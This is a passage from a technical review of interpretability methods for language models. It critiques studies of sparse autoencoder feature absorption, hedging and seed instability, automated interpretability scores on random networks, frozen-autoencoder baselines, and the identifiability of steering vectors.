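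The gain is much smaller when features rarely coincide. Two independent features that each occur in 5% of activations appear together in only 0.25%, so a latent for the combination saves only about $0.0015\lambda$ per activation. A latent for a feature missing from the dictionary would often save more. Larger SAEs do find some new features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and called them novel if they improved the smaller SAE. According to Bussmann and colleagues, Leask found that only a third of the latents were novel when the dictionary doubled. The others covered concepts similar to the smaller SAE's, but more sparsely.

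Training may also fail to reach the lowest possible loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on planted features, some of them nested. None showed full recovery or merging. The median best cosine between learned and planted directions was only 0.5 to 0.7, and the codes were about ten times as dense as the planted ones. The runs covered ten of 165 planned settings, so merging may occur in the others, as it did in the four-feature test. Still, a proof about the objective alone does not establish what a trained SAE has learned.

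### Hedging in small dictionaries

Making the dictionary smaller causes a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied an SAE with a single latent for two features, a parent and a child. The parent occurred in 25% of activations, and the child accompanied it in a fifth of those.

A latent along $p$ would miss the child completely, with an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the latent towards $c$ makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the parent is alone but better when both are present. For an SAE with no constant vector or penalty that encodes and decodes along the same direction, the best choice is the leading eigenvector of

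$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.05\\0.05&0.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

This vector is proportional to $p+0.24c$ and lowers the error to 0.038. In the trained SAE, the child's component was indeed about a quarter of the parent's. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help prevent this mixing, because adding the child's component never makes the latent fire on more inputs. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent gained a negative component of the second feature.

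To test for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They measured how far the old dictionary vectors had moved along the new ones, and subtracted their movement along random vectors. SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B showed hedging at every size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and it was far worse in those with 4,096 or fewer.

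### Words that begin with S

First letters are convenient for testing absorption because the correct answer is known for every word. Chanin and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They trained a linear probe for each letter and found the latent that best matched it. In every SAE, the latents classified words less well than the probes did.

In one SAE, the main latent for words starting with S did not fire on "short", and a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's dictionary vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the S direction from the latent's vector, setting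 the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the S direction on "short", and the main latent's failure to fire was a property of the SAE's dictionary, not of the model.

Their absorption rate is the share of words the probe classifies correctly for which the letter's main latents are all inactive and another latent, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Bussmann and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, and measured a rate of 0.49. The true rate may be higher, because the metric misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly.

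Splitting can be less harmful. One SAE had one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lowercase l. Both were easy to find, and a classifier that used both was clearly better than one that used either alone.

### Choosing the number of active latents

L0 also affects what a latent appears to represent. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many words beginning with their letter. At a high L0, the latents caught more of these words but also fired on words beginning with other letters. On average, classification was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second. But the best value differed by letter, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest one tested.

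If $k$ is too small, the SAE has to merge features. With $k=1$ in the example of colours and shapes, latents for the 20 true directions leave half of each activation's squared length unexplained, while latents for the 100 combinations explain all of it. If $k$ is too large, sparsity stops favouring the true features. For example, when $k$ equals the number of dimensions in the activation, the SAE can reconstruct every activation from any set of perpendicular axes, with one latent for each end of each axis. Nobody knows the right $k$ for a real language model, but experimenters know it for synthetic data such as that in *SynthSAEBench* (2026).

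### Decomposing the latents

Leask also trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs whose inputs are the dictionary vectors of another SAE. Many latents turned out to be combinations of simpler ones. In an example cited by Chanin and colleagues, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

Absorption and composition would produce latents like these, since a vector such as $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ is a sum of two simpler vectors. But a meta-SAE is trained with the same kind of objective as any other SAE, so it returns a sparse decomposition of any vectors it is given. The decomposition is evidence of compound latents only if it is more accurate than one for random vectors with the same covariance. Even then, the parts may not be the model's basic features. Leask et al. suggest either looking for basic features with other methods or choosing the SAE size that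 suits the task.

### Disagreement between seeds

SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. Only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if one of that run's dictionary vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% even with ten times as much training. At a similar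 L0, SAEs with the standard penalty had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones, but they explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, compared with 89% for TopK).

The unstable latents fired less often and had little effect on reconstruction. Their explanations mentioned word fragments more than three times as often as those of stable latents. Yet the subspaces they spanned were similar from run to run, which suggests the SAEs represented the same region with different vectors.

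Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with planted features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds consistently recovered the 80, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of vectors can describe points in a plane about equally well, which is the non-identifiability problem described earlier. Features that always occur together are an extreme case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions.

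Stability across seeds reflects something about the trained model, because the share of stable latents fell sharply on a GPT-2 with random weights. But a stable latent can be an artifact of the method. If absorption lowers the loss in every run, SAEs trained with different seeds can learn latents that fail to fire in the same places. SAEs with the standard penalty, which are more stable, also show absorption.

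### When a departure from the planted list may be right

The example of "short" treats $p$ and $c$ as the true features, but the data contain only two kinds of activation, $p$ and $p+c$. The features "begins with S but is not *short*" and "is *short*" describe them just as exactly. If two features always occur together, a model might also merge them, with later layers reading only the combined direction. A dictionary with separate entries for $p$ and $c$ would then be the wrong description of that model. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point by defining a concept as a set of inputs. Under this definition, a latent that appears to mix several concepts may match a single one that people have no word for.

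Real concepts are often nested too. Commas are punctuation marks, and a model may well represent both categories. When a larger SAE adds a latent for commas, that latent may capture a feature of the model that the smaller SAE had too few latents to include. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models organise concepts hierarchically.

Some features may also lie along curves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that represents a character count along a curve. Since each latent has only one direction, an SAE has to cover the curve with several latents, and a larger SAE can cover it more finely. The splitting then follows real structure in the model, but the boundaries between latents may be arbitrary, and different seeds could easily produce different ones.

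To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know how the model uses the directions. The experiment on "short" settles the question for one word in one SAE, because the model's answer depended on the shared S direction. For the two L latents, a similar test would check whether later layers treat capital and lowercase L differently. Without such a test, a split is weak evidence that finer features exist, because the SAE's objective can produce a split even if they don't.

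### Changing the objective

Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in nested groups. In Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all the groups.

Suppose the smallest group contains only the parent latent, $d_1=p$. If the latent does not fire on "short", the group's squared error there is $\|p+c\|^2=2$. If it fires with coefficient 1, the error is 1. The hole now adds 1 to the error, which outweighs the saving in the penalty unless $\lambda$ is large.

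At an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs, and averaged one latent per first letter instead of three. They explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that problems such as absorption are "artifacts of myopic training objectives".

However, the smallest groups are small dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso weighted each group's error separately. In a toy model with one parent and three children, hedging and absorption almost cancelled out when the inner group had a weight of 0.25. A much larger weight led to hedging, and a weight of zero led to absorption. Reducing the weights of the inner groups also improved several benchmark scores on Gemma-2-2B, but no single weight can always balance every feature.

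The consistency penalty of Jin, Wang and colleagues compares each latent with the one whose dictionary vector is most similar to its own. For a pair with cosine $\rho$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\rho^2\big(\|z_1\|+\|z_2\|\big),$$

where $\|z_i\|$ is the length of the list of latent $i$'s activations over a whole batch. The honest latents for $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular, so their penalty is zero. The absorbed pair has $\rho^2=1/2$. In a batch with 50 occurrences of "short" and 200 of other words beginning with S, the two lengths are $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$ and $\sqrt{100}=10$, so the penalty is about 12.

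The method's formal guarantee covers the sum of lengths without the factor $\rho^2$, and it requires the parent to occur often enough without the child. In the same batch, that sum is 22.9 for the honest pair and 24.1 for the absorbed pair. With 200 occurrences of "short" and 50 of the other words, the sums would be 30.0 and 27.1, which would favor absorption. Jin, Wang and colleagues report that 88.1% of the absorption pairs they examined met their condition. Their SAEs had the least absorption among those that preserved the model's outputs well. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption but preserved the outputs less well. The researchers also warn that the penalty may suppress real distinctions between features with moderately similar directions.

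Tree SAEs give each latent at most one parent and allow a latent with a parent to fire only when that parent fires. This prevents a child from firing in place of its parent. However, because the method imposes this nested firing pattern, the pattern is not evidence of a hierarchy in the model.

Cao and colleagues show that nested firing can be misleading. In one Tree SAE, a latent for political words such as "Republican" fired only when a latent for times such as "today" was weakly active. They therefore also require both dictionary vectors to align with a probe for the child concept, which excludes this pair. But they prove that their training loss pushes parents towards such alignment, so high alignment scores also partly result from the method. A useful control would be to train a Tree SAE on planted features with no hierarchy and count the resulting parent-child pairs.

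Each of these methods adds an assumption about features to plain sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs favour general features in the early groups, and the consistency penalty favours nearly perpendicular directions. Tree SAEs allow each feature only one parent, so a feature for "short" can't belong under both "adjective" and "begins with S". For first letters, the probes and interventions provide an independent test, and by that test Matryoshka SAEs remove most of the artifact. Most concepts have no such test, and a general latent for one of them may appear in a Matryoshka SAE simply because the first group had to reconstruct the activations with few latents.

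## Why do sparse autoencoders give readable features on random networks?

Researchers often judge an SAE's latents by whether someone can say in a few words what makes each one fire. Latents from random networks can pass this test too. A network with random weights still gives every word its own vector, and a latent that fires on a single word is about the easiest kind to describe.

### Scoring a description

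A large SAE has too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models. One model generates a short description of a latent, such as "terms related to measurements", from a sample of texts on which the latent fires. A second model uses only that description to predict where the latent fires in other texts. The latent's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

In the first version of this method, from 2023, the second model predicted the latent's activation on every token, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the real values. Newer versions use cheaper yes/no tasks. In detection, the second model identifies which texts contain a token that activates the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the correct tokens have been marked in each text. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains such a pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million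 GPT-2 latents costs about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

A high score means that the description fits the texts on which the latent fires, but the latent may still miss many other texts that fit the description. Suppose a latent fires only on mentions of watermelons, and on only half of them. A typical test set mixes 50 texts on which the latent fires with 50 random texts on which it doesn't. The first 50 all mention watermelons and the random ones hardly ever do, so the description "watermelons" scores close to 100%.

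Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such latents in an SAE with a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. They had a language model write new texts resembling those on which a latent fires. Of 1,347 latents with a score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters called 79% of the texts that failed to trigger a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, and said the same of 83% of actual examples, so poor new texts don't explain the failures. Absorption, described in the previous section, is one known cause.

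### Trained and random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the whole pipeline on null models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each.

| Version | Weights | Token vectors at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
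| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, but the same at every occurrence of a token |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, as above | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own weights before training | Pythia's own vectors before training |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector at every occurrence |

They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 64 latents per activation dimension and 32 active per token. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 latents from each SAE and made the predictions.

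In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained network and all three randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. The random networks were also much closer to the trained network than to the noise control on the usual measures of reconstruction. Heap and colleagues rechecked two models with SAEs trained on a billion tokens and got similar results, so a lack of training data does not explain the findings.

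Scores for trained and random networks differed more in small models, where latents from random networks scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues speculate that this is because larger models get larger SAEs, whose latents can be more specific. But their own checks make dictionary size alone an unlikely explanation. On Pythia-1B, they also trained SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active per token. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the default SAEs, but had similar interpretability scores to them on both trained and random networks.

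The re-randomised networks, which keep the scale of the trained weights, resembled the trained network somewhat more closely than the step 0 networks did. A researcher who compared the trained network only with step 0 networks could therefore mistake an effect of weight scale for an effect of learning.

### Latents for single words

The latents from trained and random networks differed more than their scores did. In the untrained (step 0) version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent at layer 12 fired on the word "trainers", with top examples about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. In a re-randomised network, another fired on "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen. Both latents responded to a token's spelling regardless of its meaning.

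Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. Let $p_t$ be token $t$'s share of a latent's total activation over its top examples. The entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t,$$

which is zero for a latent that fires on only one token and $\log 8$ for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

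Entropy is more informative when combined with the interpretability score, because high entropy alone does not indicate quality. The noise control had high entropy throughout, yet its latents followed no describable pattern. In random networks, latents that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained network had a group of latents that fired on many tokens and also matched their descriptions well. Researchers usually mean latents like these when they say that an SAE has found a concept.

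Defenders of SAEs had pointed to the same explanation in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the first version of the study. One commenter noted that all the sample latents from random networks in the study's appendix were single-token latents, so predicting when they fire is trivial. Another blamed the evaluation method and expected latents from random networks to look much worse on inspection. Heap and colleagues now largely agree. They changed their paper's title from one crediting SAEs with interpreting random transformers to one criticising the metrics, and they state that SAEs may capture more from trained networks.

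An SAE latent for "trainers" correctly describes how the random network's activations depend on the input token. It becomes an artifact only when someone cites its high score as evidence that training gave the network a concept.

### Does a random network preserve structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why SAEs work so well on random networks. The first is that the input already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few feature directions plus noise, $h=Dz+\varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

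$$Wh=(WD)z+W\varepsilon.$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse coefficients $z$ are the same. Random token vectors are the simplest case, because $z$ then has a single nonzero entry, for the current token. Transformers also add each layer's output to its input, so the token's original vector remains part of the sum at every layer.

The second hypothesis is that random networks create sparse structure or amplify it. Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 planted directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed both this data and Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance through a small random network with one hidden layer. SAEs could describe the original planted data much more sparsely than the original noise at the same accuracy, but the difference was small after both had passed through the network. The outputs of a random network apparently look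 fairly sparse whatever the input. GloVe word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network.

The study leaves open which effect matters more. Created sparsity could explain why SAEs reconstruct random networks well, but it can't by itself explain readable latents. Descriptions are about text, so a latent can match one only if the activations depend on the text in a consistent way. The token vectors create that dependence, and fresh noise at every token removes it. Random layers may then make the tokens easier for an SAE to separate.

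### Chess, Othello and a one-layer model

SAEs do far better on trained networks than on random ones when the networks model board games. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers, one trained on lists of chess moves and the other on lists of Othello moves. The lists don't include the board position, so a network has to work it out from the moves.

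Their tests compare latents with facts chosen in advance, such as "there is a knight on f3". For coverage, they find the latent that best predicts each fact and average the F1 scores, which combine how often a latent is right when it fires with how many cases it catches. For reconstruction, they first find the latents that are right about a fact at least 95% of the time. They then use these latents to fill in the board in new games and compute F1 again. These were the best results at layer 6:

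| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random Othello network's score of 0.27 may mostly reflect how common the facts are. A latent that always fired would have an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$ for a fact that holds in a share $p$ of positions, or 0.33 when $p=0.2$. The reconstruction scores are much less ambiguous. A latent for the token that puts a knight on f3 is not enough to reconstruct the board, because the knight may have moved or been captured since.

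The SAE is not solely responsible for these results. A later post, *evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*, reports that the Othello network's own neurons also had quite good coverage. The linear probes, which were trained with labels, did better still.

Heap and colleagues reply that board games differ from language. A rare word such as "serendipitous" has a specific meaning, so sparse structure in text tends to correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. That may be right, but the two studies also used different metrics. Karvonen and colleagues tested for particular facts that the network must compute, while automatic scoring counts any pattern that a language model can describe. Scoring the random chess network's latents with automatic descriptions would help separate these explanations. If the latents scored well, the difference in metrics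 would account for much of the disagreement.

Anthropic had tested a random network in 2023, in its first large study of SAEs, which used a one-layer transformer. Many latents from the random version fired on single tokens such as "span" and "file". Manual inspection showed that others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. Automatic scores also separated the trained network from the random one, which Heap and colleagues see as consistent with the lower scores of their own small random models.

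### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Another way to build a null is to keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) does this with three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps its dictionary vectors at random values. The soft-frozen decoder trains each vector but keeps its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The frozen encoder keeps random weights for deciding when latents fire and learns only their thresholds and the dictionary.

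The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, and SAEs with 73,728 latents. Besides reconstruction and automatic scoring, Korznikov and colleagues ran two tests from SAEBench, a standard benchmark suite. Sparse probing picks the one latent, or the five, that best distinguish a concept such as positive sentiment, and trains a probe on them. Causal editing transfers some latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents:

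| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's main claim is that its baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, the probing score comes from the frozen-decoder SAE and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline comes that close on every test. The soft-frozen SAE scores 0.659 in probing, where random guessing gives 0.5, so it has only 72% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance.

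Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the gaps were statistically significant, with three runs per SAE. They made 30 comparisons, across two SAE types, three model layers and five versions of the baselines. Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Chance would produce about 1.5 such results in 30. These counts include comparisons with some very weak baselines, one of which explained none of the variance. But three runs are too few to treat the remaining comparisons as ties.

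The editing scores at the other two layers reveal little about either kind of SAE. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. The baseline that explained no variance scored 0.485. Trained and frozen SAEs look alike at these layers because none of them edits much better than doing nothing. At layer 12, the test can show a difference, and the soft-frozen SAE still matches the trained one.

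### What the frozen SAEs still learn

Each baseline fixes one part of the SAE and trains the rest. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still has about 170 million trainable weights. Automatic scoring and sparse probing use only the latents' activations, which the encoder computes, so for the frozen-decoder baseline these tests mostly measure a trained component. That baseline's good probing score is therefore weak evidence that learning is unnecessary.

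The frozen encoder is the more relevant null for those two metrics. It had the lowest accuracy in one-latent probing, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Even its readable latents can reflect similarities that the underlying network learned. If a trained network produces similar activations for texts about deadlines, a random direction that responds strongly to one of them will tend to respond to the others. The random networks of Heap and colleagues lack such learned similarities, so the two studies test different things.

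The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Write its starting vector as $r$ and let $u$ be any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. The constraint allows

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u.$$

If $u$ is the direction of a real feature, the latent's cosine with that feature is 0.6. A random vector in 2,304 dimensions has a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{2304}\approx0.02$ with any given direction, and even the best of 73,728 random vectors would reach only about 0.09. Training can therefore align a soft-frozen latent with a feature far more closely than chance would.

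Korznikov and colleagues prove that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed range of any starting vector is below $10^{-315}$, so practically no latent can match a feature exactly. This does not support their conclusion that the baseline cannot align with features beyond chance, because an inexact match can still be a strong alignment, such as a cosine of 0.6.

Their own results suggest that this partial alignment is useful. Raising the required cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the largest possible sideways component from 0.6 to 0.31, and the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. When the same kind of random vectors were completely frozen, the score fell to 0.562. Probing scores barely depended on the constraint, as expected, because probing never uses the dictionary vectors directly.

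The experiment is still good evidence against the metrics. An SAE whose vectors must all stay close to random directions can do as well as a fully trained one at editing and almost as well in readability, so a high score on either is poor evidence that the vectors match features. A separate experiment with planted features, covered in a later section, supports the same criticism, as does Chanin's audit of SAEBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* went further and concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms. The later version presents the results as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a judgment on SAEs.

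Korznikov and colleagues also suggest that ordinary SAEs may get most of their accuracy from small adjustments to random vectors. In one run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, while most dictionary vectors were still near their starting points, and finished at 0.86. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that the reconstruction of SAEs trained with little compute appeared to have converged, but dictionaries from different seeds were hardly more alike than random ones.

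Paulo and Belrose found a 30% overlap between the latents learned from different seeds, which suggests that at least some latents move much further with longer training. Two random dictionaries of that size would have no close matches, and neither would two dictionaries whose vectors had stayed near independent random starts. The shared latents must therefore have moved well away from where they started, towards directions that the activations determine.

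## Does successful steering show what a direction represents?

Probes and descriptions of latents concern what someone can read from a network's activations. Steering changes the activations, so it looks like stronger evidence of what a direction represents. If adding a vector makes a model's replies polite, concluding that the vector is the model's representation of politeness combines three claims, and each needs different support.

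| Claim | Comparisons that support it |
|---|---|
| Adding the vector changes the output as intended | The same prompts without steering, plus a check that the steered text still makes sense |
| The change is specific to this vector | Random directions that disturb the model equally, and vectors that the same procedure fits to shuffled labels |
| The model itself uses this direction for the concept | Runs in which the researcher removes the direction or swaps its value with another run's, and pushes no larger than the variation in ordinary text |

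Comparing steered with unsteered output also serves as a positive control, which shows that the experiment can detect an effect at all.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Let $o(h)$ be the logits, the model's scores for every possible next token, as a function of the activation $h$ at one layer. For a small push,

$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of sensitivities. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which logit $i$ changes with coordinate $j$ of the activation. If $Ju=0$, then $J(v+u)=Jv$, so $v$ and $v+u$ have the same first-order effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ steer equally well, although their cosine is only 0.2.

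*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) concludes from this argument that steering vectors are not identifiable. The argument needs a nonzero $u$ with $Ju=0$, which exists exactly when the rank of $J$ is smaller than the number of coordinates. A typical model has about 4,000 coordinates and 50,000 logits, so the shape of $J$ does not guarantee that such a $u$ exists.

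Some networks have a direction that never affects the output. GPT-2 subtracts the average of the coordinates whenever a layer reads the activation, so adding the same number to every coordinate never changes the output, whatever the prompt and however large the number. Llama and Qwen models rescale activations without subtracting the average, so they lack this particular direction.

The matrix also changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath call two vectors equivalent only if they give the same outputs for all prompts and strengths, but their proof chooses $u$ for a single matrix. Suppose $J$ had rank 1,000 for every prompt in a model with 4,096 coordinates, and the directions that affect the output were unrelated from one prompt to the next. Four prompts would leave a 96-dimensional space of vectors with no effect on any of them, and a fifth would eliminate that space. Real prompts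 probably share many of these directions, so the space may shrink much more slowly.

Outputs more plausibly respond weakly to some directions than not at all. If the output is a thousand times less sensitive to $u$ than to $v$, adding a $u$ about as long as $v$ makes almost no difference, but adding a much longer $u$ would matter. So $v$ and $v + u$ are approximately equivalent only while $u$ is short enough, and the linear approximation also fails for long steering vectors.

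Venkatesh and Kurapath expect $J$ to have a low effective rank, but they measure the rank of the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, which cannot exceed 199 for any model. This covariance also describes how activations vary, not how outputs respond to them.

### The orthogonal test

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on two models and five traits (an earlier version of the paper covers formality, politeness and humour). For each trait, they steered with a vector $v$ and with $v+u$, where $u$ was a random vector of length one perpendicular to $v$. The average difference between the two sets of trait scores was 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is negligible by the usual conventions. They conclude that many different vectors have equivalent effects on behaviour.

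How different the vectors were depends on the length of $v$, which the paper does not give. The cosine between $v$ and $v+u$ is

$$\frac{\|v\|}{\sqrt{\|v\|^2+1}},$$

or 0.71 if $v$ has length 1 and 0.98 if it has length 5. The earlier version instead chose the length of $u$ so that $v+u$ would be about as long as $v$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum is always longer than $v$, and a sum at most 5% longer has a cosine of at least 0.95 with it. The two vectors may therefore have been nearly the same.

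Adding a vector of length one changes the activations only modestly, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) report in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the average variance per coordinate is about 0.01 in a middle layer of that model. Over 4,096 coordinates, this implies a typical activation length of at least 6.4, so $u$ was at most about a sixth as long.

Even a longer $u$ would probably have changed the scores very little. A trait score is a single number, so its gradient with respect to the activation is a single vector $g$, and steering changes the score by about $\alpha\,g\cdot v$. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has a typical cosine of 0.016 with $g$. If $v$ has a cosine of 0.2 with $g$, adding an equally long random vector changes the effect by about 8%. This would be true even if $J$ had full rank and no two vectors had the same effect on the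 logits. Citing similar scores as evidence that steering vectors are not identifiable therefore mistakes a method artifact for a property of the model.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's own measurement of the logits supports this reading. A perpendicular vector as long as $v$ shifted the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as $v$ did, so $Ju$ was far from zero. The trait scores presumably do not capture this change in the output.

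The experiment also lacks a positive control, since none of the paper's tables compare steering with no steering. If $v$ had no effect on the scores, $v$ and $v+u$ would score alike anyway. This is a serious possibility because in the earlier version, with ten random vectors per trait, $u$ *alone* did 96% to 101% as well as $v$. If $Ju=0$, adding $u$ alone should do nothing, so it could match $v$ only if $v$ did nothing either. If $Ju\neq0$, the argument about equivalent vectors does not apply to $u$.

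Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted vectors for the same traits by two methods, and the cosines between the results ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. In principle, two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 can have the same first-order effect on the output, but if they are equally long, at least 77% of each one's squared length must contribute nothing to that effect. The vectors might also differ because of sampling noise, or because one of them does not steer the model at all. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing each vector's effect with a no-steering baseline and checking how similar the vectors from each method are when it is applied to two halves of the data.

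### Seven vectors for one behaviour

Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), provides better evidence that different vectors can have similar effects, because it compares steering with no steering. Braun steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and measured how much steering changed the gap between the logits of the two answers.

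For each set, Braun computed mean differences from seven types of prompt. Some included instructions or worked examples, and some already ended with the answer. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors from all seven types shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, and by similar amounts. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt were usually easy to steer with the others. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, likewise found that geometrically distinct refusal directions had similar behavioural effects.

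However, the effects of Braun's vectors for different prompt types were much less closely related on individual questions, and some were negatively correlated. Vectors with similar average effects can therefore work on different questions.

### Why steering fails for some behaviours

Steering moved about a third of Braun's test questions in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector with no systematic effect would also move about half of the questions the wrong way, so there is little sign that steering worked on the datasets near 50%.

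Two properties of the training activations predicted success. One was how well the individual differences agreed with their mean, the steering vector. In the most steerable datasets, the differences were about twice as long as their mean, and in the least steerable ones more than four times as long, because their components in other directions cancel out in the mean. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable ones.

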